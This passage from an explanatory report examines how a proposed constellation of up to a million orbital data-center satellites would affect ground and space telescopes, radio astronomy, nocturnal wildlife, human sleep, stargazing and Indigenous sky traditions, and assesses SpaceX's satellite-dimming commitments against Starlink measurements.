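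They then extrapolated to a million satellites. In 2025, about 10,000 satellites launched since 2020 were in low orbit, so a million would be a hundredfold increase. The chance of a streak cannot simply increase a hundredfold, but the expected number of streaks can. A chance of 4.0 percent corresponds to an average of 0.041 objects per exposure, because

P = 1 − e^(−N)

where P is the chance of at least one object and N is the average number. Multiplying N by 100 gives 4.1, and P rises to 98 percent. Mallama and colleagues conclude that satellites would compromise nearly every wide image of a few seconds during several hours of each night.

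The limit to "several hours" matters because the measurements are averages over the night. For satellites at 500 km, Earth's shadow covers 6 percent of the sky when the Sun is 10 degrees below the horizon and 86 percent when it is 30 degrees below. The chance of a streak is therefore higher than the average at twilight and lower at midnight. This is also why the result is compatible with Jangid and colleagues' yearly average of 20 percent.

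The measured density can also be applied to Rubin. In an exposure of t seconds, a round field of area A and width w should catch about

N = d × (A + w v t)

objects, where d is their density and v their speed. With a hundred times today's density, a 30-second exposure would contain about 8 streaks brighter than magnitude 7, averaged over the night. In Jangid and colleagues' simulation, the average is about 70.

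A difference in this direction is expected. Mallama and colleagues assume that the new satellites would be as bright as today's and orbit at the same heights, but caution that both assumptions may be wrong. SpaceX's data centers would be several times larger, and most would orbit higher, where they stay in sunlight longer. The researchers also note that many may be in sun-synchronous orbits and that a single site does not sample all orbits equally.

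Rayworth and colleagues also took measurements in Ontario, from which they predict 0.34 streaks per 30-second Rubin exposure during the twilight hours when satellites are most visible. A hundredfold increase would raise that to 34, about a third of the simulation's median of 100. Both sets of measurements support the finding that almost every twilight exposure would contain many streaks, but they can't confirm how bright the unbuilt satellites would be or the losses that depend on their brightness.

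Mallama and colleagues extrapolate from today's satellites and forecast a much milder effect for the unaided eye than Boley and colleagues do. They estimate that the ring-shaped part of the visual field where the eye is most sensitive at night would contain about 90 satellites and 306 stars brighter than magnitude 6. In Boley and colleagues' model, which treats satellites as matt spheres, satellites brighter than magnitude 6 outnumber such stars by about 65 to one at dusk. The ratio is higher because the satellites in that model are much brighter and the model focuses on the worst hour. Mallama and colleagues add that people would notice the satellites more than the stars because moving objects attract attention.

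### Which science would suffer most

Lost pixels do the least harm to studies that combine many exposures of the same patch of sky. Rubin's software leaves masked pixels out when it stacks the images, and the other exposures fill the gap. Losing 2 percent of the data makes a stack only about 0.01 magnitudes less sensitive.

Light that escapes the masks is a greater danger for these studies. The faint wings of streaks build up in the stack and can look like real structures, such as the streams of stars that galaxies pull out of each other. This leftover light can also make galaxies along a streak appear stretched, all in the same direction. That interferes with mapping dark matter, which astronomers do by measuring how its gravity slightly stretches the images of distant galaxies.

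Kandula and colleagues report that this error is within the statistical uncertainty of the measurements and that astronomers could remove it by discarding galaxies within 2 arcseconds of a mask. But Jangid and colleagues point out that the workshop planned for about 100,000 satellites and that few participants expected more within a decade. With hundreds of streaks in an exposure, astronomers would have to discard many more galaxies.

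Observations of short-lived events are more vulnerable to streaks because later exposures cannot replace a spoiled one. A supernova may stay visible for 100 days, so one missed observation matters little. A flare on a star lasts about an hour, and Rubin may record it only once. The observatory also sends alerts when something in the sky changes, so that other telescopes can follow up. To avoid false alarms, it withholds alerts for detections that coincide with known satellites. The more streaks an image contains, the more often this filter will also suppress a real event.

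The search for asteroids that appear close to the Sun in the sky would probably suffer most. Some of them could hit Earth, and astronomers can see those approaching from the Sun's direction only in twilight, low above the horizon, so the search cannot move to a darker hour. Rayworth and colleagues call this the "twilight bottleneck" and note that observatories also take calibration images in twilight.

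Satellites can be especially bright in that part of the sky. *Simulated impact on LSST data of Starlink V1.5 and V2 satellites* (Kandula, Tyson and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include two SpaceX engineers, found that the newer Starlinks look brightest nearly overhead and low in the sky toward the Sun. Data centers may behave differently, but they too would have large, smooth surfaces that reflect sunlight forward at shallow angles.

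Small losses add up in an asteroid search because each asteroid must be detected several times. Rubin typically needs six observations to establish that a moving point is a new object in the solar system, according to Jangid and colleagues. If each exposure loses 7 percent of its pixels at random, the chance that all six observations survive is 0.93⁶, or about 65 percent. More observations could make up for some of the lost ones, but there are few chances to observe an asteroid near the Sun. The brighter sky background near twilight would also hide the faintest asteroids, including those that no streak crosses.

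## What about infrared, radio and space telescopes?

Once satellites enter Earth's shadow, they stop interfering with optical telescopes on the ground but still interfere with infrared and radio telescopes. A data center's radiators glow in the infrared and its electronics leak radio waves whenever its computers run, day or night. Telescopes in low orbit have a different problem because they fly among the satellites.

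### How much heat a satellite gives off

The computers in AI1, the first version of SpaceX's satellite, would draw 120 kilowatts on average, and the radiators would have to shed nearly all of it as heat. The solar array would give off even more. About 950 kilowatts of sunlight would fall on its 700 square meters of cells. If the cells reflect a tenth of that and turn about 170 kilowatts into electricity, the array would radiate the remaining nearly 700 kilowatts from its front and back.

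The temperature of a radiator follows from the power P it sheds and its surface area A:

T = [P / (εσA)]^(1/4)

Here σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε is the emissivity, about 0.9 for a good radiator. With AI1's 110 square meters of radiator, the formula gives a radiator temperature of about 110 °C if only one side radiates and about 50 °C if both do. At those temperatures the glow is strongest at wavelengths of 8 to 9 micrometers, in the mid-infrared. Telescopes on the ground can observe between about 8 and 13 micrometers because the air is fairly transparent at those wavelengths.

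At 10 micrometers, such a radiator facing the telescope from 1,000 km away would be about as bright as the brightest stars in the infrared sky. But it would cross the view quickly, and mid-infrared cameras on the ground cover only a small patch of sky, often about an arcminute wide. Hainaut's streak counts for the FORS2 camera imply one or two crossings of such a patch every five minutes. These cameras also take very short exposures, because the air glows at the same wavelengths, so astronomers could discard the few that a satellite spoils. Hainaut counted only sunlit satellites, though, and those in Earth's shadow would also appear in the infrared.

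This estimate suggests a modest loss for small-field cameras, but nobody has tested it. Boley and colleagues listed infrared and submillimeter observations as a concern but did not model them. SpaceX told the FCC in March that there is no widely accepted standard for satellites' heat. It said it was working with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds many US observatories, to work out which wavelengths its satellites would emit and how strongly.

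Astronomers have measured thermal emission from satellites at millimeter wavelengths. *Detection of Thermal Emission at Millimeter Wavelengths from Low-Earth Orbit Satellites* (Foster, Chokshi and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for known satellites and rocket stages in data from the South Pole Telescope, a 10-meter dish. The data included 140 observations of two Indian rocket stages, 60 of them made while the stages were in Earth's shadow. The stages were equally bright in shadow and in sunlight.

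For an object at about room temperature, they calculate the brightness at a frequency of 150 gigahertz (GHz) as

S = 0.2 Jy × (A / 1 m²) × (1,000 km / d)²

where A is the area facing the telescope and d the distance. The jansky (Jy) is the radio astronomers' unit of brightness. By this formula, 800 square meters at 1,000 km would give 160 janskys. The objects that Foster and colleagues measured were roughly half as bright as the formula predicts, so 70 to 160 janskys is a reasonable range for a satellite seen face-on. The brightest natural source in the telescope's main survey field reaches about 5 janskys. At these wavelengths, brightness increases only in proportion to temperature, so the large array would matter more than the hotter radiator.

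### Three sources of radio interference

Many radio observatories are in remote places where hills block signals from transmitters on the ground, but the hills don't block signals from satellites overhead. Satellites can interfere with radio observations in three ways.

Satellites transmit radio signals to send data to users or report to their operators. If a satellite crosses a radio telescope's line of sight while its beam points at the telescope, the signal can overload the receiver. *SNIFFLES I* (Indermuehle and Lourenço, 2026) cites a forecast that planned Starlink, OneWeb and Guowang communications satellites alone would cause such encounters every few minutes. Radio astronomers would lose about 15 percent of their data in the affected bands. Transmitters also produce weaker signals outside their assigned band, including harmonics at two, three or more times the intended frequency.

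Electronics unrelated to a satellite's transmitter also emit radio waves, and Indermuehle and Lourenço list power converters, onboard computers and networking equipment as sources. They followed satellites from four constellations with a 22-meter dish in Australia for 376 hours and recorded 2,345 detections of all kinds between 1 and 26 GHz. They used the Doppler effect, the change in frequency caused by a satellite's motion, to tell harmonics from stray radiation. A third harmonic shifts three times as much as the original signal, while radiation from an independent source on the satellite shifts only once. One version of Starlink emitted stray radiation at 2.7 GHz in 77 percent of the observations at that frequency.

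At lower frequencies, Grigg, Tingay and Sokolowski (2025), in *The Growing Impact of Unintended Starlink Broadband Emission on Radio Astronomy*, examined 76 million images of the whole sky that they made with a prototype station at the Australian site of SKA-Low, a very large radio telescope under construction. They identified 1,806 Starlink satellites, 703 of them in a band around 150 megahertz that international rules protect for radio astronomy. In the worst data sets, nearly 30 percent of the images contained a Starlink satellite. Grigg and colleagues warn that Starlink's stray radiation alone could prevent SKA-Low from achieving one of its main goals, detecting faint radiation from hydrogen in the early universe.

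The third kind of interference comes from satellites reflecting radio signals sent from the ground. Grigg and colleagues detected four Starlink satellites reflecting the signal of an FM radio station in Geraldton, about 300 km from the telescope. A data center's much larger array could reflect more, depending on its orientation.

Satellites already in orbit may emit too much radio interference for some observations. *Towards Genuine Coexistence* (2026) combined measured emissions from these satellites and found that they exceed the international threshold for harmful interference over the whole sky, at every frequency tested between 1 and 14 GHz. It concludes that high-sensitivity work with single dishes at these frequencies is already "foreclosed". Exceeding the threshold doesn't prove this, because astronomers still obtain useful data above it, but it does mean there is no margin left for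 a million more satellites.

### SpaceX's answer on radio

In its petition against SpaceX's application, the American Astronomical Society (AAS) expressed concern about the combined harmonics of the whole constellation, according to SpaceX's reply of March 2026. SpaceX answered that the AAS had misunderstood how the system would work. It said the satellites would exchange data almost entirely by laser and would use radio in the Ka-band, near 19 GHz and above, only as a backup for commands and troubleshooting when a satellite's laser links fail. Filters would suppress the harmonics, according to the company, and the total would not grow with the size of the constellation because few satellites would transmit at once.

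This is a good answer to the concern about harmonics if laser failures are rare. SpaceX does not say how many satellites it expects to be using the backup at any time. If one in a hundred were doing so, 10,000 would be transmitting, nearly as many as there are Starlinks in orbit today.

The reply does not address stray radiation from electronics, which lasers do not reduce. Every working data center would carry computers and equipment to convert more than 100 kilowatts of power, and Indermuehle and Lourenço identify both kinds of hardware as sources of this radiation. Total emissions would grow with the number of satellites. How much each satellite would emit depends on its shielding, and SpaceX has published no figures. The company also says nothing about reflected ground signals.

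Some of the data would also reach the ground by radio rather than laser. SpaceX plans to send the data centers' traffic through Starlink, which reaches its users by radio, so a large increase in traffic could increase Starlink's intended transmissions.

SpaceX says it cooperates with radio observatories, including by steering Starlink's beams away from telescopes, and reports no harmful incidents. Indermuehle and Lourenço call the company's cooperation exemplary. They add that SpaceX now measures stray radiation in a shielded chamber before launch, but that some appears only in orbit, after the satellite has unfolded its arrays. There is no agreed way to measure this radiation in orbit. *A measurement-based approach to EPFD calculation* (2026) proposes a method that converts radio images of the whole sky into the measure of combined interference that regulators already use.

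### Antarctic observatories

Astronomers built telescopes at the South Pole because the air is cold and very dry and the same stars stay up all year. Several of these telescopes map tiny differences in the strength of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The data-center rings would always be partly above the Antarctic horizon, and their heat and radio emissions, unlike the visible streaks, would not depend on the season.

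So far the harm is small. Foster and colleagues estimated the combined heat of all large satellites in the telescope's survey area and found that it does not contribute significantly to the map. Their catalog lists 2,286 large objects in low orbits that rise high enough in the sky to matter. SpaceX's rings alone would total about 600,000 satellites, each with a far larger surface than most of those objects.

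The South Pole Telescope is better protected than would be expected from these numbers, because sun-synchronous orbits miss the pole by several degrees. SpaceX's ring satellites would reach at most about 37 degrees above the horizon there, and Blue Origin's about 39. The rings would therefore pass just below the telescope's main winter survey, which covers 41 to 71 degrees, but they would cross the lowest fields of its summer survey, which reach down to 28 degrees.

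A station farther from the pole would have less protection. The rings would pass overhead at Concordia, a French-Italian station at 75° S. *Understanding the impact of satellites on radio astronomy observations* (2025) predicts that telescopes in Chile and Hawaii, nearer the equator, will detect the heat of many more satellites than telescopes at the South Pole will. SpaceX's inclined satellites would add to the number over Chile, since they spend much of their time near 30° latitude, close to the Chilean sites. The background surveys in Chile may therefore lose more than the one at the pole.

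Observations of short-lived events are harder to protect from satellites than maps are. A satellite can look like a brief flash from a distant star or galaxy, and astronomers must know exactly where the satellite was to rule it out. Foster and colleagues often found satellites several arcminutes from the positions predicted by public orbital data, an error larger than the telescope's beam, which is about one arcminute wide. SpaceX says it shares more accurate predictions about once an hour, which should help.

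Transmitters can also disturb these telescopes from outside the area they are observing. NASA's CloudSat satellite carried a cloud radar that transmitted at 94 GHz, inside one of the South Pole Telescope's bands. Although the radar pointed down and away from the telescope, Foster and colleagues calculated a brightness of 77 janskys, which agreed well with their measurements. SpaceX's backup radio would operate at 19 GHz, and its fifth harmonic would fall in the same band, at 95 GHz. *Review of Radio Frequency Interference and Potential Impacts* (2022) notes that an accurate assessment for such surveys would require measuring satellites' harmonics and the power they emit to the side.

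### Trails in space telescope images

In December 2025, Alejandro Borlaff, Pamela Marcum and Steve Howell of NASA's Ames Research Center published a forecast in *Nature* for telescopes in low orbit. As they explain in *Low Earth orbit space telescopes are getting blocked by internet satellites*, they simulated thousands of observations by four telescopes while raising the number of satellites in steps to one million. The simulated satellites reflected light from the Sun, Earth and Moon and gave off their own heat.

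Their main forecast assumed 560,000 satellites, the number companies and governments had proposed by then. SpaceX filed its application for a million data centers about two months later. Nature Asia's *Astronomy* (2025), the publisher's summary, gives the results for each telescope. The researchers have since corrected the results for ARRAKIHS, as their project page, Sparkles' *Simulations* (2026), explains. They had assumed this telescope would point much closer to Earth's edge than its designers intend, and the correction reduced its predicted trails per image from 69 to about 3.

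| Telescope | Images with a trail | Trails per image |
|---|---|---|
| Hubble (NASA and the European Space Agency, ESA) | 39.6% | 2.14 |
| SPHEREx (NASA, infrared) | 96% | 5.64 |
| ARRAKIHS (ESA, proposed), corrected | 92% | 3.22 |
| Xuntian (China, planned) | 96% | 92 |

For comparison, 4.3 percent of Hubble's images from 2018 to 2021 contained a trail, according to Spaceflight Now's *Study* (2025).

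Borlaff, Marcum and colleagues then tested the model on a real telescope in *SPHEREx confirms predictions for artificial satellite trail pollution in Low Earth Orbit* (2026). They examined 6,000 SPHEREx images from 2025 by eye and found trails in 73 percent, with an average of 2.18 trails per image. Within the uncertainties, this average agrees with the 2.42 that the original model had predicted for the roughly 20,000 satellites and large pieces of debris then in orbit.

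A telescope can have trails in most of its images and still lose little of its data. *The SPHEREx Satellite Mission* (2025), written by the telescope's team, puts the loss from satellite streaks at about 0.1 percent. The model gives a similar figure, 0.07 percent of the field of view.

Borlaff and colleagues also updated the forecast to include SpaceX's data centers and two other large constellations.

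| Updated forecast | Hubble, 1 million satellites | Hubble, 1.84 million | SPHEREx, 1 million | SPHEREx, 1.84 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a trail | 72% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Trails per image | 9.5 | 16.6 | 101.5 | 189 |
| Field of view affected | 4.7% | 9.3% | 7.9% | 14.7% |

SPHEREx orbits at 700 km and points away from Earth, so it sees few of the satellites below it. In the original model, one million satellites would leave 8.7 trails per SPHEREx image. In the updated model, the same number of satellites would leave nearly 12 times as many trails, mainly because the new constellations would orbit higher.

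The forecast for SPHEREx may now be too high. Borlaff and colleagues describe the added constellations as orbiting at 1,000 km or more, but SpaceX's satellites would orbit at 1,002 km or lower. In the company's March layout, about half of them orbit near 700 km, the same altitude as SPHEREx. The telescope also follows the terminator, as SpaceX's rings would, so many satellites would orbit close to it.

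Infrared telescopes in orbit would record the satellites' heat as well as the sunlight they reflect. For the large data-center designs proposed in 2025, Borlaff and colleagues calculate that the trails would be 4 to 5 magnitudes brighter in the infrared than in visible light. Dark coatings might make satellites warmer and therefore brighter in the infrared. Turning an array edge-on to the ground can expose more of it to a space telescope.

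NASA told the FCC that SpaceX's laser links might interfere with sensitive instruments in orbit and with star trackers, the cameras that spacecraft use to tell which way they are pointing. SpaceX replied that it had begun talks with NASA on how to avoid this.

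## What could the added light do to wildlife and to people?

Many nocturnal animals navigate by the Moon, the stars or the Milky Way, and experiments show that some lose their way without them. Environmental groups fear that orbital data centers would disrupt wildlife worldwide. Their evidence comes from streetlights, buildings and city skies, so how well it supports this fear depends on how similar satellite light is to light from those sources.

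### Animals that steer by the night sky

*The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects*, a review, lists black carpenter ants, earwigs, harvester termites and several moths among the insects that navigate by the Moon or stars. Sand hoppers, which are small crustaceans, use the Moon to find their way along beaches, and in the laboratory they respond to an artificial moon in the same way. Some songbirds that migrate at night find north or south from the point around which the stars turn. Seals may also navigate by the stars.

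Each spring, billions of Australia's Bogong moths fly up to 1,000 km to mountain caves they have never visited, and in autumn they fly back. In *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night*, Dreyer, Adden and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stars alone could guide them. They caught migrating moths and attached each one to a thin rod that let it turn in any direction. Because the moths also have a magnetic sense, the researchers canceled Earth's magnetic field with electric coils. Then they projected a moonless local sky above each moth, at natural brightness, and recorded its heading for five minutes.

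In spring, 70 moths flew on average toward 168 degrees, roughly south. In autumn, 54 moths flew on average toward 341 degrees, roughly north. Both headings were correct for the season. When the researchers rotated the projected sky by 180 degrees, the average heading turned by 187 degrees in spring and 174 in autumn. When they scattered the stars at random but kept the total light the same, the moths no longer shared a direction, which shows that they had been following the pattern of the sky and not its brightness.

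The moths can also keep their course without seeing the stars. Outdoors, with the magnetic field intact, 44 moths kept their northward autumn heading under heavy cloud. On clear nights with the Moon up, 95 moths flew north and still flew north three hours later, after the Moon and stars had moved. The Moon's strong extra light did not disorient them, at least while they could also sense the magnetic field.

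The African dung beetle *Scarabaeus satyrus* uses the Milky Way or the polarization pattern of moonlight to roll a ball of dung in a straight line away from its rivals, which takes only a few minutes. Foster, Tocco and colleagues (2021) studied how city light affects this in *Light pollution forces a change in dung beetle orientation behavior*. According to their summary for the *AVA Virtual Spring Meeting 29th March 2021* (2021), a vision conference, they compared beetles at an urban and a rural site under moonlit, starlit and overcast skies, and used a calibrated camera to record what the beetles could see.

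The urban site was a rooftop in central Johannesburg. Foster said in a University of Würzburg announcement that beetles with a direct view of city lights behaved unnaturally but still kept to a course. Those that saw a light-polluted sky but no bright buildings "were completely disoriented". The researchers concluded that animals living between the city and the wilderness may suffer most, since they can see neither stars nor streetlights.

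Both experiments compared a few fixed conditions, so they don't show how much added light it takes to disorient an animal. Johannesburg is also an extreme case, because the sky over a large city center is often tens of times as bright as a natural sky.

### How satellite light compares

The counts in *Rings in the Sky* allow an estimate of the total light SpaceX's satellites would add. For 6 p.m. in midwinter at latitude 30, Boley, Lawler and Rein count 5,100 satellites brighter than magnitude 0 and about 61,000 more brighter than magnitude 3. If each satellite were only as bright as the faint limit of its brightness group, all the satellites above the horizon would together give as much light as 9,500 stars of magnitude 0. The actual total in their model is probably about twice that. A dark, moonless sky gives as much light as about 420 such stars.

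| Source of light | Compared with a dark, moonless sky |
|---|---|
| SpaceX satellites, 7 magnitudes fainter than the matt sphere | at least 0.04 times |
| SpaceX satellites, 5 magnitudes fainter | at least 0.2 times |
| SpaceX satellites as bright as the matt sphere | at least 23 times |
| Half Moon | about 25 times |
| Full Moon | about 280 times |
| Ground under a street lamp (10 lux) | about 9,000 times |

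Without effective dimming, the constellation would light the landscape at dusk about as strongly as a half Moon, or somewhat more. Animals already live with that much light for part of every month, but the constellation would produce it every clear winter evening and again before dawn. Animals that use moonless hours to hide from predators would lose some of those hours. At low and middle latitudes, the hours around midnight would stay dark.

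For a beetle that steers by the Milky Way, contrast matters more than total light. Light scattered from undimmed satellites would make the sky between them more than twice as bright, cutting the Milky Way's contrast by more than half. If the satellites were as dim per square meter as Starlinks, the scattered light would brighten the sky by only 1 or 2 percent, far too little to hide the Milky Way from an animal that can see it now.

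### Moving points or a second Milky Way

Animals would also see the satellites themselves, and what they saw would depend on their eyes. *A Deep Learning Biomimetic Milky Way Compass* explains that the Milky Way, unlike individual stars, is large enough to be useful to eyes with high sensitivity but low resolution. To such eyes, a dense ring of satellites would probably blur into a band of light rather than look like thousands of moving points.

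That band could be brighter than the Milky Way, whose brightest parts are at most a few times as bright as the dark sky beside them. Jangid and colleagues forecast a sky 11 times as bright, which is plausible in and near a ring at dusk. If SpaceX met the IAU's limit, the ring would be much fainter than the bright parts of the Milky Way.

Dreyer and colleagues have some evidence that a false band could affect a moth. They recorded from 28 cells in the moths' brains that responded to the turning night sky, and tested six of them with a bright dot in place of the Milky Way's brightest region and a plain bar in place of its stripe. Five of the six responded to both. So these cells do not need a realistic sky to respond, and a bright ring might activate them too.

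Whether that would do harm depends on how long the animal must hold its course. A dung beetle could probably steer by a ring, because the ring as a whole shifts by only about a degree in five minutes. A migrating moth needs a true compass direction for weeks. The stars rise about four minutes earlier each night, while the ring returns at the same solar hour, so a moth that mistook the ring for stars would follow a bearing that drifts. This is speculation, and the moth's magnetic sense might correct the error.

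Birds have sharper eyes and would see the satellites as separate points. A satellite overhead at 1,000 km moves about 0.4 degrees a second, roughly 100 times as fast as the stars turn. Tens of thousands of such points might make it harder for birds to find the center of the stars' rotation, or birds might ignore anything that moves so fast. The moth experiment doesn't establish how satellites would affect even moths, because its random skies removed the real pattern of stars, whereas satellites would add to it.

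None of these experiments used real or simulated light from satellites, so the warning about wildlife is an inference from other kinds of artificial light. Ruskin Hartley, who heads DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, has acknowledged a similar uncertainty about orbiting mirrors. "We don't know how a space mirror is going to disturb wildlife," he told NBC, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. He added that artificial light had affected every nocturnal animal that scientists had studied.

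### The environmental groups and SpaceX

In July 2026, DarkSky International, joined by Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, asked the FCC to study the combined effects of all the orbital data-center applications before approving any. Their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026) notes that a third of vertebrates and most invertebrates are nocturnal. The groups warn that birds could exhaust themselves on migration or breed too early, bats could lose roosts and feeding grounds, and insects could fail to reproduce. They name two endangered Hawaiian seabirds, Newell's shearwater and the Hawaiian petrel, among the species at risk. They also state that artificial light reduces plant diversity by up to 43 percent and plant growth by up to 33 percent.

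Judging by their titles, the studies behind this list concern artificial light in general. The plant figures come from experimental grassland, and the bat study tested LED lighting. The ground under a street lamp receives hundreds of times as much light as even undimmed satellites would give, so these percentages can't be used to estimate the size of a satellite's effect. The findings still support the groups' request for a study, because many kinds of organism respond to light at night and nobody knows how little light is enough to cause a response.

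The petition also suggests that metals from satellites burning up in the atmosphere could disturb Earth's magnetic field and confuse animals that navigate by it, though the petitioners call this idea speculative. Such a disturbance would matter to moths that use the field as a backup for navigation.

News coverage has sometimes overstated the evidence. Gohd (2026), in *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism*, describes bats that starve because light makes them miss their insect prey and mountain lions that no longer roam freely at night. Both examples concern light pollution in general, but the article then asserts that such effects would "doubtless grow" with a million "blinking" satellites. No measurement supports that certainty, and working satellites shine steadily for most of a pass.

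Several warnings about body clocks and ecosystems are also about a different project, Reflect Orbital's mirrors, which would aim sunlight at chosen places on the ground. DarkSky International says those places could become more than three times as bright as under a full Moon and warns that such light would disrupt wildlife. Scientific American was also describing the mirrors when it reported that a brighter sky could disturb animals' daily rhythms.

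Satellites would add light even in places far from any lamp, which supports the groups' argument. Gaspar Bakos, an astronomer at Princeton University, told Frommer that light pollution is currently "concentrated in cities", but that satellites would leave "no place to retreat". Animals in remote reserves have had no exposure to city light, and they would have no streetlights to steer by if the stars became harder to see.

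SpaceX had already responded to similar concerns in March, when it told the FCC in a single sentence that its brightness mitigations would address possible effects on wildlife and on human circadian rhythms, the body's daily cycles. If the dimming works, this is a reasonable answer about total light. Satellites 7 magnitudes fainter than the matt sphere would add several percent to the light of a moonless sky at dusk, and much less later in the night.

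SpaceX's answer on wildlife depends on dimming its satellites to magnitude 7, but the company cites no ecological evidence, and the target is based on the needs of astronomers. Some nocturnal animals detect fainter light than people do, and the target limits the brightness of each satellite, not the combined light of a million.

### Sleep and body clocks

Northwestern Now's *A brighter night sky could damage health and well-being* (2026) quotes sleep researchers at Northwestern University on the plans of SpaceX and Reflect Orbital. Kristen Knutson says that light at night disrupts circadian rhythms and can impair health. Fred Turek, a neurobiologist, says people noticed in the 1930s that London's streetlights were altering birds' breeding season, because light at night makes short winter days seem long. The article warns of light at "daylight-level intensity" only from Reflect Orbital's mirrors.

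The July petition goes further, listing lost sleep, suppressed melatonin (a hormone the body releases in darkness), and associations with breast and prostate cancer. It quotes a United Nations report that found "strong evidence" that chronic exposure to light at night raises the risk of cancer, diabetes, obesity and heart disease.

That evidence may be sound, but it involves much brighter light. Undimmed data centers would light the ground to a few hundredths of a lux, and a room lit to 100 lux is thousands of times as bright. Most people also sleep indoors, and the satellites would be brightest around dusk and dawn. Data centers are therefore unlikely to affect human sleep directly at any brightness in the published forecasts.

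Turek's point about day length is harder to dismiss for animals, because the rings would add light as day turns into night. After natural twilight faded, undimmed satellites would keep the landscape about as bright as it is when the Sun is 10 or 11 degrees below the horizon. No one knows whether any species would perceive this as a longer day.

### Stargazing

For people, the loss of the starry sky is a better-supported concern than harm to health. Novelly (2026), in *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it*, reported that networks of data centers could make stargazing "nearly impossible". That is a fair description of dusk if the satellites are as bright as the matt sphere, because they would outnumber the visible stars many times over, but it overstates the effect around midnight at low and middle latitudes, when the rings would be below the horizon. If SpaceX met its target,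 people would see few of its satellites without binoculars.

The time of night still matters because many people look at the stars in the evening. On winter evenings, when darkness comes early enough for young children to see the stars, the rings would be high in the sky. City light already hides most stars from many people, but they can travel away from it, whereas undimmed satellites would be just as visible from a desert.

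Places that attract visitors with dark skies could lose tourism revenue. According to the petition, DarkSky International has certified 34 units of the US National Park Service, and almost half of the visitors in a survey might come less often if the night sky got worse. The petition puts projected visitor spending on dark-sky tourism on the Colorado Plateau at $5.8 billion through the 2020s. The survey recorded intentions rather than behavior, and the projection covers all dark-sky tourism, not just the part that satellites would drive away. Summer visitors would also be less affected than winter visitors, because the rings would set at about the time a midsummer sky becomes fully dark.

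### Indigenous knowledge and the Arctic sky

Traditional navigators in Hawaii and elsewhere in the Pacific cross the ocean without instruments. They use a star compass, a mental map of where particular stars rise and set on the horizon. The three groups argue in their petition that satellites could obscure these stars.

Satellites would rarely cover a star, but they could make stars hard to pick out. In the sphere model, bright satellites outnumber bright stars at dusk by more than 1,000 to one. A navigator could tell satellites from stars by their movement, but satellites appear to move more slowly near the horizon, where navigators read the star compass. Over Hawaii, SpaceX's inclined satellites would add to the problem in the first and last hours of the night. The problem would largely disappear if SpaceX dimmed its satellites to magnitude 7. No trial has measured how well navigators would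 cope.

Bond University's *A new night sky* (2026) argues that satellites would harm Indigenous oral traditions, hunting, navigation and spiritual practice, and that regulators, who mostly examine technical details, have no category for such losses. It also predicts a "shifting baseline", in which each generation accepts a more degraded sky as normal, and says that today's children will be the first to grow up without the sky all earlier generations knew. Children in bright cities already grow up without that sky, so the claim applies best to communities that still have it. The article offers no data, but part of its argument holds without any. If stories and ceremonies refer to a particular sky, a visible change to that sky affects them even when every star can still be found.

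Arctic communities would have the least chance to avoid the rings. In the Canadian town of Inuvik, a ring would be up all night from autumn to spring, and the summer sky never gets dark. People there would therefore have satellites in view nearly whenever they could see stars. The only relief would come in the weeks around the December solstice when one of SpaceX's two rings is partly in Earth's shadow.

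The geometry behind this is solid, but the brightness is as uncertain as it is elsewhere. The forecasts do not examine the effect on people. Someone in Inuvik who uses the stars to travel, teach or tell stories in winter could not avoid the added light by waiting until later in the night, as a stargazer in Arizona could.

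## Can the satellites be made dim enough?

Most of the harm to optical astronomy and the visible sky depends on how much sunlight each satellite reflects. SpaceX says it will dim its data centers, and it has been dimming Starlink satellites since 2020. Measurements of those satellites are the best available test of whether its methods will be enough.

### What SpaceX has promised

In its March 2026 reply to objectors, SpaceX called magnitude 7 its "target" and its "goal". It did not guarantee that figure or predict a magnitude for any design.

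SpaceX cites the IAU's magnitude-7 limit for its target but does not mention that the limit is stricter above 550 km. A magnitude-7 satellite at an altitude of 1,000 km would be 1.8 times as bright as the IAU recommends there. SpaceX also does not say whether magnitude 7 is an average or a maximum brightness. The difference is large because a satellite's brightness changes with the viewing angle. Brightness measurements of one recent Starlink model have a standard deviation of 0.63 magnitudes. With that much variation, keeping about 98 percent of sightings fainter than magnitude 7 would require an average of about 8.3, which is a third as much light as an average of 7.

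The target also covers only "operational brightness", so it does not apply to satellites that are still climbing. SpaceX says it takes the brightness of climbing satellites seriously. It also says a Starlink spends one to three days on checks and then 15 to 17 days climbing. Boley and colleagues assumed a data center would take two months to climb. If data centers climbed as fast as SpaceX says Starlinks do, about 1 percent of the constellation would be climbing at any moment instead of 3 percent.

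SpaceX told the FCC that it was testing ways to shade each satellite's body, radiators and solar arrays and to turn them away from angles that reflect light to the ground. It also listed two features of the constellation's layout: a small number of orbital planes, and inclinations that keep those planes at steady angles to each other. These features make the satellites' positions more predictable but do not dim the satellites.

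A week later, the American Astronomical Society (2026) replied that most of SpaceX's current satellites are brighter than magnitude 7. SpaceX had already set itself this goal in a Starlink update in April 2020. Boley and colleagues cite that update as an example of the original pledge, and write that some operators who once aimed for magnitude 7 now consider it unrealistic.

Boley and colleagues credit SpaceX and Amazon with voluntary efforts to dim their satellites. They cite no brightness commitment from Blue Origin or Cowboy Space, although they used both companies' filings to build their models.

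### Shading and turning the satellite

SpaceX built a Starlink model, the VisorSat, with visors that shaded the Earth-facing side of its body so that this side would reflect no direct sunlight. The first full batch launched in August 2020. *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU* (Mallama and Cole, 2025) reports that, at a standard distance of 1,000 km, VisorSats were on average 1.3 magnitudes fainter than the original Starlinks, which means they sent about 30 percent as much light to the ground.

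However, the visors interfered with the lasers that connect satellites to each other, so SpaceX left them off the next model, V1.5 (Mallama 2026, *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites*). At the same distance, V1.5 satellites were more than twice as bright as VisorSats. SpaceX may face the same conflict again, because its data centers would exchange nearly all their data by laser.

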